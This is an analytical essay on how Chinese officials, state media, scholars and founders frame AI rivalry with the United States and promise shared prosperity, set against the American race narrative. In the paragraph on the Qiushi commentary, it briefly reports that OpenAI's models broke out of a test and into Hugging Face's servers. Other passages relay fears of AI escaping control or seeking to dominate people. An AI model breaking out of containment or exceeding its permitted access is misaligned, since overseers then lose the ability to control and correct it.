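# Chinese elite narratives about AI competition and abundance, compared with the Western race framing

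## Who speaks for China on AI, and how much weight does each voice carry?

Chinese elite narratives about artificial intelligence (AI) are the accounts that officials, state media, scholars and company founders in China give of what AI is for, whom China is competing with and who will benefit. In one recurring narrative, AI is a strategic technology in which China has to catch up with the United States and then overtake it. In another, AI is a source of shared prosperity for Chinese citizens and for poorer countries. American politicians and company heads more often describe a race that one country will win by being the first to build machines more capable than people.

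A narrative here is a pattern that many speakers repeat over years. It may not match what they privately believe or what the state funds. The elite are people whose positions let them set policy, spend public money, decide what official newspapers print, advise those who do, or direct a leading laboratory. Some carry more weight than others, which foreign coverage often misses. When the American broadcaster CNBC quoted Party tabloids ahead of Party officials, a writer in the small magazine Novasia complained in *Please Avoid Chinese Tabloid* that it had reversed the hierarchy.

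### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has also used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, which causes confusion. When Meta's AI chief warned that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* included a note that he was not using the word in the president's sense. Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is the very fast rise in capability that could follow.

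AEI's *China's AI Strategy* says that Chinese policy centres on diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary industries and services, and that officials care far more about adoption than about AGI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu favour open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models closed and sell access to them.

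Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Export controls are US restrictions on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Washington imposed controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and has since loosened them in part. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends that decision.

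### From the Politburo to the company founder

The Chinese Communist Party stands above the government. According to Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*, a seven-member Standing Committee holds the real power in the Politburo, the Party's top body of about two dozen officials, and the General Secretary, Xi Jinping, has come to hold nearly supreme power over the whole system. The State Council, China's cabinet, ranks below them. Xi has widened the gap by moving decision-making functions from government bodies to Party ones, as described in *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress.

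Xi's words therefore carry the most weight. Every five years he delivers a report to the Party Congress, which Snape, in *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course*, calls arguably the most important Party document. Between congresses, the most authoritative texts on AI are his speeches and the readouts, or official summaries, of Politburo meetings. Some of these meetings are "collective study sessions". According to the translator's notes to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), these sessions take place roughly every six weeks and cover one policy issue, with a lecture by an outside expert and remarks by Xi. Two have been on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025.

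A readout of this kind sets a direction and usually leaves funding and deadlines to others. Ministries sometimes follow up later, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, which gives the example of the industry ministry's 2021 blockchain guidance quoting a 2019 study session. On AI, the clearest recent example from the top leadership is Xi's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. He asked his audience to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", in the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Officials who draft AI rules now have to take that aim into account, though Xi did not specify what control would require.

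State Council documents turn directions into tasks for ministries and provinces. The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 set the aim of making China a global leader in AI by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes how the science ministry coordinated the work, provinces wrote their own strategies and competed with subsidies, and officials directed existing government venture funds towards AI. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, but the plan can explain at most part of the jump because it appeared only midway through 2017. AI Plus, the State Council's programme of August 2025 for putting AI into every sector, has the same rank as the 2017 plan.

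Ministries and regulators write the rules that companies must obey, but their drafts carry much less weight than their final texts. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI that required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have achieved. Scholars held roundtables and proposed changes, Baidu and other firms lobbied quietly, and the final version in July 2023 was milder.

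Safety frameworks are less binding than rules, so they are good evidence of what regulators worry about but weaker evidence of what they will enforce. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), a trade-press summary, describes a framework that Chinese authorities issued in 2024 and expanded in 2025, with warnings about systems that might "break loose". The government is only now turning the framework's principles into concrete rules for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf.

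*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the Party's theory journal. Publication there shows that editors close to the leadership found an argument acceptable, and beyond that its weight depends mostly on the post its author holds. The journal's website also carries less authoritative material. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (Zhong, 2026) appeared there in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commentary cites Xi's four proposals from the July conference, then blames the episode on America's market-led approach to safety. The proposals are Party policy, but the criticism of America is an opinion that doesn't commit the state to anything.

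*People's Daily* is the Party's main newspaper, and Novasia places it at the top of the state media. Its commentaries don't create policy but tell officials how to understand existing policy. This is useful because leaders often signal a change of priority through small differences in wording. The Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report* notes that even many Party members miss those differences, and that Party experts publish explainers in the months after each congress. The newspaper also publishes discussions of open questions. In January 2026 it ran *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a dialogue between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Peng and Zeng 2026). Its publication there makes superintelligence a respectable subject, though it doesn't mean the Party shares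 Zeng's views.

Think tanks attached to ministries come next. Their analysts advise the officials who draft plans, so their writing can give early notice of policy, though it binds no one. One of the most prominent is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which works under the industry ministry. In May 2026 its president published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape") in *Qiushi* (Yu, 2026). The article begins, as is customary, with Xi's instructions and the two Politburo sessions. Readers can learn something new about the advice officials are getting from the analysis that follows such an opening.

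*Global Times* is a nationalist tabloid under *People's Daily*, and Novasia ranks it lowest among the official media. Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the Sinica podcast on China, said in The Big Picture's *Chips, spies and a lame duck* that it often plays bad cop to the Foreign Ministry's good cop. Its writers can be rude in ways diplomats cannot, and Beijing can disown them. In late November 2026, after the *New York Times* ran an opinion article predicting a Chinese panic over AI, *Global Times* replied in *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* that Americans were "freaking out over America's own AI freak-out".

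Scholars speak for themselves, even the well-connected ones. Gao Wen lectured the Politburo at its 2018 session on AI and sits on a national advisory committee. He told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is the main thing" and that fears should not lead to limits that hold AI back, according to SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* ("Chinese experts see no need to slow AI development"), which relays a *South China Morning Post* report in Russian. Zeng Yi, also part of the establishment, appears as a voice for caution in an interview that *China Daily* ran under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Some scholars also dispute the official story of growth. In *High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform*, Zhou warns against betting on AI to revive the economy. Zhou was once deputy director of the research office at the Central Party School, where the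 Party trains its officials.

Company founders' statements commit at most their own companies. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* cautions that such remarks are often personal views, because many firms have no agreed definition of the term. It also reports the opinion of Zhu Song-Chun, who heads a general AI institute in Beijing, that most people use the term to raise funds. Still, founders decide which models their companies build. The ranking measures only how far a statement binds the Chinese state, and a founder whose statements do not bind it may know more about the technology than anyone in the Politburo.

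### Two terms that change in translation

In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 (要重视通用人工智能发展). This is the Chinese term for AGI, a machine with human-level ability across the board, but it literally means "general" or "all-purpose" artificial intelligence and can also describe a system that does several jobs instead of one. If the Politburo's members meant AGI, China's leaders had taken up the goal of the most ambitious American laboratories. But they may have meant general-purpose AI and simply been responding to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months before.

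English-language readers interpreted the sentence differently. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* treated it as apparently the first use of "AGI" in a statement attributed to Xi, but cautioned about the word. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* used "general artificial intelligence" and listed three possible renderings in a footnote. The footnote also gave a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily*, a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which fits neither reading neatly. A *People's Daily* article a couple of months later leaned towards the modest reading. As ChinaTalk recounts in a staged debate from early 2025, the article referred to the Politburo meeting, contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI, and described general-purpose AI as still in its early stages.

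William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think the concern over how to translate 通用人工智能 is misplaced. In Mercy Kuo's interview *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, they said their team had gone through thousands of Chinese documents and found the term interchangeable with "AGI". Authors often print "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. The term's history also supports their view, since the researcher Pei Wang proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as AGI. Yet CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* translates it as "General Purpose AI".

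The disagreement shrinks when we consider who is writing. If a scientist adds "AGI" in brackets, the intended meaning is clear. The Politburo added no such note, and the explanation in *People's Daily* points to the weaker meaning, so "AGI" in an English version of a Party text is partly the translator's decision. The five-year plan of March 2026 raised the same problem with the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore paths for developing" 通用人工智能. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* drew the objection that "general-purpose AI" was the better translation. The verb matters as much as the noun here, because exploring paths towards something is a weak commitment on either reading.

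The other term is 智能爆发. In November 2026 *Qiushi* printed a warning that in such an event AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, translates the term as "intelligence explosion" but reports that some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst". 智能 means intelligence, and 爆发 is used for volcanic eruptions and epidemic outbreaks. In English, "intelligence explosion" has a technical meaning, a runaway process driven by recursive self-improvement, while a "burst" is a sudden surge from any cause. The translation therefore determines whether the journal printed a specific hypothesis from Western AI safety research or a warning about very fast progress. Both readings include the threat to human survival, so the choice affects the mechanism but not the gravity of the warning.

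### What public texts cannot settle

Chinese texts are censored before they are translated. The Cyberspace Administration's 2022 rules required recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy" and socialist values, and the authorities control what newspapers print. A lack of public dissent is therefore poor evidence of agreement. Published dissent is more informative. Zhou can openly dispute the economics of high technology, which suggests that the leadership has not settled that question or does not mind the argument.

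Officials and editors also address two audiences, one Chinese and one foreign. On 10 September 2026 a Chinese news site carried a *Global Times* report on warnings from Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig's translation (2026), in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, shows that the newspaper relayed those fears to Chinese readers without mockery. Eleven weeks later, its English edition ridiculed American anxiety. The contrast may partly reflect genre, since the first text is a news report and the second a polemic. The interview with Zeng Yi also changed for foreign readers. Its Chinese headline was a neutral one about why the world was paying attention, while China Daily's English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), carried the subtitle that urged slowness. Someone who read only the English would think state media more committed to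 caution than the Chinese headline suggests.

Most foreigners read Chinese sources only in English translation. Council on Geostrategy (2022), a British think tank, observed that too few of them are competent in Chinese and that the Party has its own peculiar political language. They depend on translators, who are more likely to choose a surprising essay than another restatement of policy. Even when the selection is faithful, a translation can leave things out. CSET's English version of the April 2025 readout makes Xi sound more confident than he was because it lacks a sentence, found in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, that admits weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies.

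It is even harder to know what leaders believe in private. Teams of anonymous drafters write the major speeches and policy papers. In *Ghostwriters of Reform*, one of these drafters, the rural-policy official Zhao, compares the work to dancing in shackles. A phrase may reflect Xi's conviction, a compromise between ministries, or a drafter's habit. Intelligence agencies have trouble with this too. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024), an article in the CIA's journal, calls China a longstanding "hard target."

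Analysts draw different inferences from what official texts leave unsaid. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* finds that Xi's 2018 speech on AI "presupposed AGI ambitions" although he never used the term. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, noted that the 2025 readout mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the Party's message had changed little while the technology was changing fast. Toner's observation is safer because any reader can check it, but it does not show whether the Politburo dismisses superintelligence, has yet to think about it, or discusses it only in private.

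## How do Chinese officials and commentators describe the contest with the United States?

Chinese leaders say little in public about superintelligence, but they have talked about technological competition for years. They describe AI as a field where China has to win the initiative. They seldom name the United States as the rival, though few Chinese readers would doubt that they mean it.

### The ambition and the history behind it

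In its 2017 plan, the State Council described AI as a "major strategic opportunity", hoped for a "first-mover advantage" and wanted China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, according to Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*. Western readers soon connected the plan with Made in China 2025, an industrial policy, and "civil-military fusion", the policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. They concluded that Beijing wanted to dominate AI. The plan's wording only partly supports that conclusion. "First-mover advantage" does imply a rival who comes second, because only one country can move first, but China could have the largest innovation centre without other countries losing theirs.

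Xi gave his reasons on 31 October 2018, at the Politburo's first study session on AI. He compared AI to the lead goose in a flying formation, because progress in AI pulls other technologies along. He called its rapid development a strategic question and said China's ability to seize the chance offered by a new round of scientific and industrial revolution depended on it. An article on Laoyaoba, a Chinese semiconductor news site, quotes both remarks and adds that whoever takes the initiative in AI will have more say on the international stage. Officials still repeat Xi's formula, as the think-tank president Yu did in *Qiushi* in May 2026. Yang Xiujun (2024), a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, surveyed Xi's statements on AI and put "strategic opportunity" first among four themes, before the technology's uses, its ethics and people's livelihoods.

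A "new round" of industrial revolution recalls the earlier ones, which China missed. Industrialised foreign powers then defeated it and carved it up. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin, a China scholar at Yale Law School, describes the lesson Chinese reformers drew from this. Kang Youwei, a late Qing reformer, wrote that Europe's strength had "nothing to do with philosophy" and came from material power. He proposed sending students abroad and applying what they learned to industry and the navy. Deng Xiaoping reached much the same conclusion after 1978. American power later gave Chinese leaders more reasons to hurry. The Gulf War of 1991 convinced them that their army was decades behind, and Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 revealed how far American surveillance reached.

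Bequelin thinks talk of an AI "race" hides this history. He is right that China's wish to escape weakness is older than its rivalry with the United States and would exist without it. But in his own examples from 1991 onwards, Chinese leaders measured themselves against the United States and tried to close the gap, which is a large part of what people mean by a race.

### What Xi told the Politburo in April 2025

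In the published readout of the April 2025 session, Xi did not mention the United States. He said that China had to 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI, which the newsletter Sinocism renders as "seize the initiative and gain the advantage". CSET's translation of the Xinhua text has "win superiority", which sounds more like a race because it suggests being ahead of everyone. 优势 means an advantage, which a country can have in some parts of a field while it lags in others.

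He admitted weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies just before he told officials to face the gaps and redouble their efforts. To become self-reliant, China was to concentrate its resources on high-end chips and foundational software, the basic programs that other software needs to run, until it had a complete system under its own control. Sinocism took this as bad news for Nvidia and good news for its Chinese rival Huawei, and concluded that the two countries had reached "the point of no return" in building separate AI systems, whatever Washington did about export controls. That conclusion goes further than the text, since a government can pay for domestic chips and still let companies buy American ones until the domestic ones are good enough.

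Xi wanted to use the new whole-nation system (新型举国体制) to develop AI. This is the leadership's term for mobilising the state, laboratories and firms behind a technological goal. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) translates this as "the new system for mobilizing resources nationwide". Companies are supposed to lead the new system, unlike the old one, under which state institutes built China's atomic bomb in the 1960s. Xi asked for companies to work with universities, research institutes and users. He said the government could help through measures including tax policy, procurement, intellectual property rules, finance and access to public facilities. He didn't explain who decides when a company and the state disagree, for example when a laboratory would rather train its models on Nvidia's chips than on Huawei's.

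Xi also told officials to put applications first. He listed China's strengths as abundant data, a complete industrial system, many settings in which to use AI and a huge market. These all help a country use AI, while the weaknesses he admitted concern inventing it. The emphasis on applications is therefore partly a decision to compete where China is already strong. Four months later, the State Council made this emphasis the basis of AI Plus.

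Xi ended the speech on a more generous note, saying that AI could be an "international public good" and that China would help developing countries of the Global South build their capabilities. Sinocism likened this to a reply to a draft American rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to computing power. If it was a reply, even this offer of help had a competitive purpose. But Xi was speaking to the Politburo, and state media published his remarks in Chinese for a Chinese audience.

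### Chen Yixin's article

In mid-September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security and head of China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a long article in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine of the internet regulator. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* ("China's security minister warns that AI could help foreign forces threaten Communist rule") called it the highest-level and most detailed official account so far of AI's security risks, although Xi's speech in July ranks higher. Chen's article is detailed, but it borrows from that speech, as Puel (2026) points out in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"). A minister's signed article shows how the security services want other officials to think about AI, but it gives those officials no new duties.

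Chen wrote that AI had become 全球科技竞争的主战场, the main battlefield of global technological competition, and 大国战略博弈的新赛道. The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security* translates the latter phrase as "a new track for major power strategic rivalry", while Cowhig prefers "arena" to "track". 赛道 literally means a racetrack, but in business Chinese it has come to mean a sector. Xi used it that way in April 2025 when he spoke of opening new tracks for the industries of the future. Chen therefore may not have meant a race, although "battlefield" is harder to read as neutral.

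He began with Xi's guidance. China should treat AI as a strategic industry, use the new whole-nation system, rely on itself and put applications first, and the purpose of it all should be the well-being of humanity and a better life for the people. Then he listed six dangers:

- Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and undermine the political system.
- New models, among which he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, make it cheap to find and exploit flaws in software.
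- Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, while careless Chinese users type sensitive data into foreign AI products.
- Certain countries monopolise the technology.
- AI develops faster than laws and ethical rules can follow.
- AI is changing warfare, as the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel had shown.

The monopoly charge bears most directly on the contest. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* ("Security minister lists six major AI risks") quotes it in full. According to Chen, certain countries exploit their lead in basic theory, model architectures and computing power. He says they blacklist companies, control technology, monopolise industry standards and build closed-source ecosystems in the name of national security, and so keep other countries from advanced equipment. Part of this is plainly true. Washington does blacklist Chinese firms and restrict chips, citing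 national security. But American companies keep their best models closed largely for commercial reasons, and most would probably do the same if nobody in Washington worried about China. Chen also concedes that others are ahead in theory, architectures and computing power. Xi had acknowledged the weakness in theory the year before.

Chen had made similar accusations before. In an earlier article for the same magazine, he listed AI as one of several cyber risks and described online rumours as the most common hazard (Liu, *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*). In September 2025 he called foreign attempts to hold back China's cyber industry the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity. He also complained that some countries were exploiting their first-mover advantage, which the State Council had wanted for China in 2017 (Jiang, *Security minister warns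 of growing cyberthreats*, 2025). In April 2026, in *Qiushi*, he listed the technology contest between great powers among six threats to the country, alongside separatism and terrorism (Trivium China, *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape*, 2026). He devoted an entire article to AI five months later.

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the *New York Times* that Beijing approaches AI safety as a struggle with adversaries rather than a shared humanitarian task. World Journal reports his view that Chen was signalling that China would never give up data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. Much of Chen's list of dangers supports the adversarial reading, since several come from foreigners. But "never" is Gao's prediction, and Chen also called for international cooperation and fair and open global rules, leaving open what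 China might trade for them. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that Chen had timed his article to answer the American calls for a slowdown that came out the same weekend.

### The language used abroad

Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, prefers comparisons with sport. In an interview with *Newsweek* in May 2026, before President Trump's visit to Beijing, he contrasted a track meet, in which athletes spur each other on, with a boxing match, in which one side must lose. According to the Chinese text that HK01 published, he added that nobody should gain an edge by tying up a competitor's hands and feet. Xinhua's *Interactions between heads of state provide irreplaceable strategic guidance for China-U.S. relations* reports that he warned against an "Iron Curtain" and a "Star Wars-style rivalry" in AI. He repeated the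 *Star Wars* comparison on the eve of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September and said that competition should be healthy and stay within limits, according to the business outlet Caixin.

After that visit, Xie told *Newsweek* that relations between the countries should be "a race of catching up with one another", without a winner and a loser. He wanted both governments to install "guardrails and brakes", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). He thus kept the word "race" but rejected the idea that one country must win, which suits China as the country in second place. If each country is entitled to catch up, the United States should not hold China back, so his position amounts to a request that Washington relax its export controls, with nothing comparable required of China. In the same interview he listed four red lines for Washington,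 which am730, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives as Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system and China's right to develop. American chip controls probably fall under the right to develop.

At the end of September, *Beijing Review*, a state magazine for foreign readers, went further and published an attack on the race metaphor itself. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná argues that the image of two sealed national teams is misleading because modern AI depends on researchers, supply chains and open-source software that cross borders. He adds that the language serves interests, noting that OpenAI has described AI as a race that America "can and must win" while arguing for infrastructure and favourable policy. He also warns that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. If each side assumes that any restraint will let the other pull ahead, both will speed up.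 American restrictions then push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances prompt Washington to tighten the restrictions, even if neither side wanted the escalation.

This is a good argument, and it applies to Chen's "main battlefield" as well as to OpenAI. But it is the signed opinion of an outside contributor, and *Beijing Review* itself had used the race metaphor four days earlier, when it introduced an interview, *The Complementary in the Competitive* (Peng, 2026), with a line about the balance between the two countries in "the global AI race". Paraná doesn't deny the rivalry. He thinks AI is too important to both countries' economies and militaries for competition to soften, and he wants the two governments to manage it through regular talks.

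### Tactics or conviction?

Chen describes a battlefield and Xie a track meet, but Xie's softer language may simply be tactical. Ambassadors have to sound agreeable, and Xie gave these interviews around meetings between Xi and Trump. State media also toned down Chen's language for foreigners. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reduced his monopoly charge to a complaint about restrictions on access to technology and left out his reference to closed-source ecosystems. Beijing also acted competitively. When Anthropic released Mythos, which finds security flaws automatically, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed domestic companies to match it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint (2026).

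But tactics don't explain everything, since officials often keep the conciliatory language when they address Chinese readers. UDN's *喊話中美應為AI安護欄 陸駐美大使：非搞競賽、拉鐵幕* ("Ambassador calls on China and the US to put up AI guardrails") reports that the embassy published Xie's autumn interview in Chinese on its WeChat account. Xi talked about winning the advantage and about an international public good in the same speech. China Daily also let its English readers see the rivalry, keeping the phrase "strategic battleground" in its summary of Chen.

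Li Yan (2026) condemned zero-sum thinking at length in *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？* ("Why cling to the old thinking of rivalry in a new age of intelligence?"), an October 2026 article for a Chinese business audience. Li heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank that foreign analysts generally link to Chen's ministry. The article blames Washington for such thinking, but it was not written to win over Americans.

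Chinese officials probably believe both that AI is a contest they must not lose and that the contest should leave room for everyone. Their sincerity about the second belief is hard to test while China is behind in chips, because holding it requires no sacrifice from them. Critical minerals, where China leads, offer a better test. Beijing has restricted their export, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, notes in her introduction to Di Dongsheng (2025), *Sino–US Strategic Competition in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Chen condemns that kind of measure when Washington applies it to chips. Officials can say that they were only responding in kind, but the episode suggests that they object less to export controls than to being subject to them. Officials then choose, partly for tactical reasons, which belief to present to a given audience and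 how bluntly to state it.

### Encircling the cities from the countryside

Chen and Xie don't explain how China would come out ahead, but scholars and commentators do. One unusually complete theory comes from Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with officials at the state planning commission and the Foreign Ministry. He borrows his central image from Mao Zedong, who built up his strength in the countryside during the civil war before challenging his opponents in the cities.

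Di contrasts how the two countries develop AI. American companies, he writes, are like Daoists in search of immortality. They expect a general model to reach sudden enlightenment, surpass the best experts in every field and keep improving by itself. Chinese companies are more like an old craftsman who keeps refining his skills, in mines, ports, hospitals and workshops, and who earns money from customers from the start. His example is MegaRobo, a profitable firm that automates laboratories for makers of drugs and semiconductors. Di suspects that the American breakthrough will never come because AI may keep approaching it without reaching it. He offers little evidence for this, yet his strategy depends on it, because winning customers country by country takes decades. Those customers would matter much less if an American laboratory built a system that could improve itself in the meantime.

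In this plan, cheap open models are meant to win over the developing world, which takes the place of Mao's countryside. By giving their models away, Chinese companies attract foreign developers and undermine American hopes of a monopoly. Di calls this letting others "hitch a free ride with China". The comparison with Mao fails here because the peasants in his base areas lived under Communist administration and supplied his armies with recruits and food, while a programmer in Nairobi who downloads a Chinese model has no obligation to China and can quickly switch to another.

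Di argues that data and cash flow will decide the outcome. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and he believes the country that gets their data and money will improve its AI faster. He therefore wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI, including driverless cars, household robots, and medical and even military systems. He says Beijing should do this with a "land-grabbing" mentality and accept losses if necessary.

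But free models do not serve this purpose very well, because when people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the company that made it receives neither data nor money. Cars, robots and online services can send data home if the host government allows it. Selling them at a loss brings in revenue but uses up cash, so someone in China has to pay for the expansion until prices rise. Higher prices would then drive away the customers whom low prices had attracted.

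Di also has to account for the American lead in computing power, which requires chips and electricity. He argues that American chip sanctions created a Chinese supply chain that would otherwise not exist, that the two sides have reached a stalemate, and that China will probably counterattack within five years. As evidence of the stalemate, he cites Beijing's refusal of the weakened chips that Nvidia designed for China. However, ChinaTechNews reported in a March 2026 headline that Beijing had approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200, which suggests that Chinese companies still wanted American chips.

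Di's case on electricity is stronger, since American generation has grown slowly for years. Arcesati adds that China's control of critical minerals strengthens its advantage, because chips and the power equipment for data centres both need them. But the constraint Di imagines on American computing would arise only if the United States relied on solar, wind and batteries, whose supply chain China dominates, and Di himself says that Trump wants to drill for oil and gas.

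Di is least convincing on talent. He credits Chinese success in algorithms to an inborn ethnic gift for mathematics and offers photographs of Olympiad winners and research teams as evidence. He also worries that the most gifted people will leave for American salaries and that this could decide the contest, but a campaign for the Global South would not keep them in China.

Finally, he expects the American AI boom to end like the internet boom of the late 1990s, between 2026 and 2030. It is too early to judge that forecast, but one of his reasons, that some firms found AI-written code less efficient than programmers' manual work, is less convincing now. In September 2026 a DeepSeek engineer predicted that AI would most likely match him within a year at the specialised code he writes for work, according to ChinaTalk. Arcesati suspects that China may have an AI bubble of its own, in an economy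 designed to tolerate inefficiency and falling profits.

### Rival theories

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, has a lower opinion of China's current position. In an August 2026 Guancha interview, *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* ("What difficulties does China face in AI competition with the US?"), she said that Chinese models still trail the best American ones. She also said that China has yet to prove itself in core technology, the use of AI in industry, and the international network of developers and users around its models. Di, by contrast, counts industrial use among China's existing strengths and wants China to compete on it.

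Cai thinks American pressure will change the nature of the contest. The first Trump administration targeted particular companies such as Huawei. Under President Biden, she explains in the English version published by Fudan University, controls spread to chip design, manufacturing equipment, software and memory, until they targeted the whole process by which China builds advanced AI. If Washington now acts against Chinese models as well, she expects Chinese companies to stop trying to catch up with closed American models and compete for the world's open-source developers instead.

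That plausibly explains the incentives. But developers choose open models partly for their quality, and China can't make good models without the chips it lacks, so shifting the competition to another area does not remove the problem. Cai's work also gives reason to doubt that scholars say opposite things at home and abroad. *Shared safety responsibility*, her China Daily article for foreign readers, discusses common guardrails, which one can want while expecting fierce competition.

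Victor Gao, a well-known commentator on Chinese foreign policy, sees far fewer obstacles. In a July 2026 speech, *高志凯：AI领域，美国已无法形成对中国的绝对压制* ("In AI, the US can no longer hold China down completely"), he claimed that China has what it needs to move from catching up to leading. His long list of advantages includes the political system, manufacturing, talent, Chinese-language data, a vast number of users, plentiful electricity, top computing resources and quantum computing. He doesn't compare any of these with what the United States has. His claim about computing resources is strange, because Xi has told the Politburo that China must still master high-end chips. Gao also believes that open models will beat closed ones, but doesn't say how their makers will pay for the next generation.

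Yet Gao is more worried than Di about the technology itself. Di doubts that superintelligence will arrive, while Gao thinks AI may develop a will of its own and try to dominate people. He also thinks that if China and the United States fail to cooperate, both may lose and AI may benefit most. This worry is in tension with his confidence in Chinese leadership in AI, because the leading country would be taking the field towards the danger he describes.

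Li Yan's October article questions whether anyone can win in the sense that Di intends. Li argues that large language models may be superseded, and that researchers are already working on systems that model the physical world. AI also changes too quickly and unpredictably for any one country to foresee or control it, and leaders and latecomers alike are exploring without knowing where it will lead. Export controls can slow AI's spread in places but can't stop it. On this view, rushing to dominate today's models is a poor investment because they may soon be obsolete.

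The argument has two weak points. Li applies it only to Washington, although Di's call for diplomatic pressure and subsidised conquest of foreign markets is just as zero-sum. And a delay can greatly benefit the country that imposes it if the technology improves quickly in the meantime.

Another group of writers who look to Mao focus on time. In *On Protracted War* (1938), Mao argued that China could defeat a stronger Japan by surviving the first attacks, holding out through a long stalemate and only then counterattacking. Di applies these stages to chips. An anonymous essay republished by the Chinese portal Sina in June 2026, *人工智能的论持久战* ("On protracted war in artificial intelligence"), applies the idea to AI as a whole. It says that AI has gone from a product race between a few companies to a matter of national capability, in which chips, electricity and models all count. An unsigned essay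 on a portal carries little authority, but it illustrates the assumption behind Chinese strategies of patience in AI, which is that the American laboratories cannot win quickly, just as Mao's plan depended on Japan being unable to do so.

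## What prosperity do Chinese leaders promise from AI?

A strategy of patience works only if AI brings benefits in ordinary factories, hospitals and shops while American laboratories pursue something bigger. Chinese officials say that as businesses and public services adopt AI, productivity will rise, the country will produce more and better goods and services, and the whole population will share the gains. The government has detailed plans for adoption but much vaguer ones for sharing the gains.

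### From adoption to shared gains

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, drafted the AI Plus programme for the State Council. According to 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site, the agency expects it to raise demand, speed up the shift to new sources of growth, attract foreign investment and let everyone share AI's benefits. The agency also admits that people disagree about what AI is for, that suppliers and users have trouble finding each other, and that many projects fail in the "last kilometre" before practical use.

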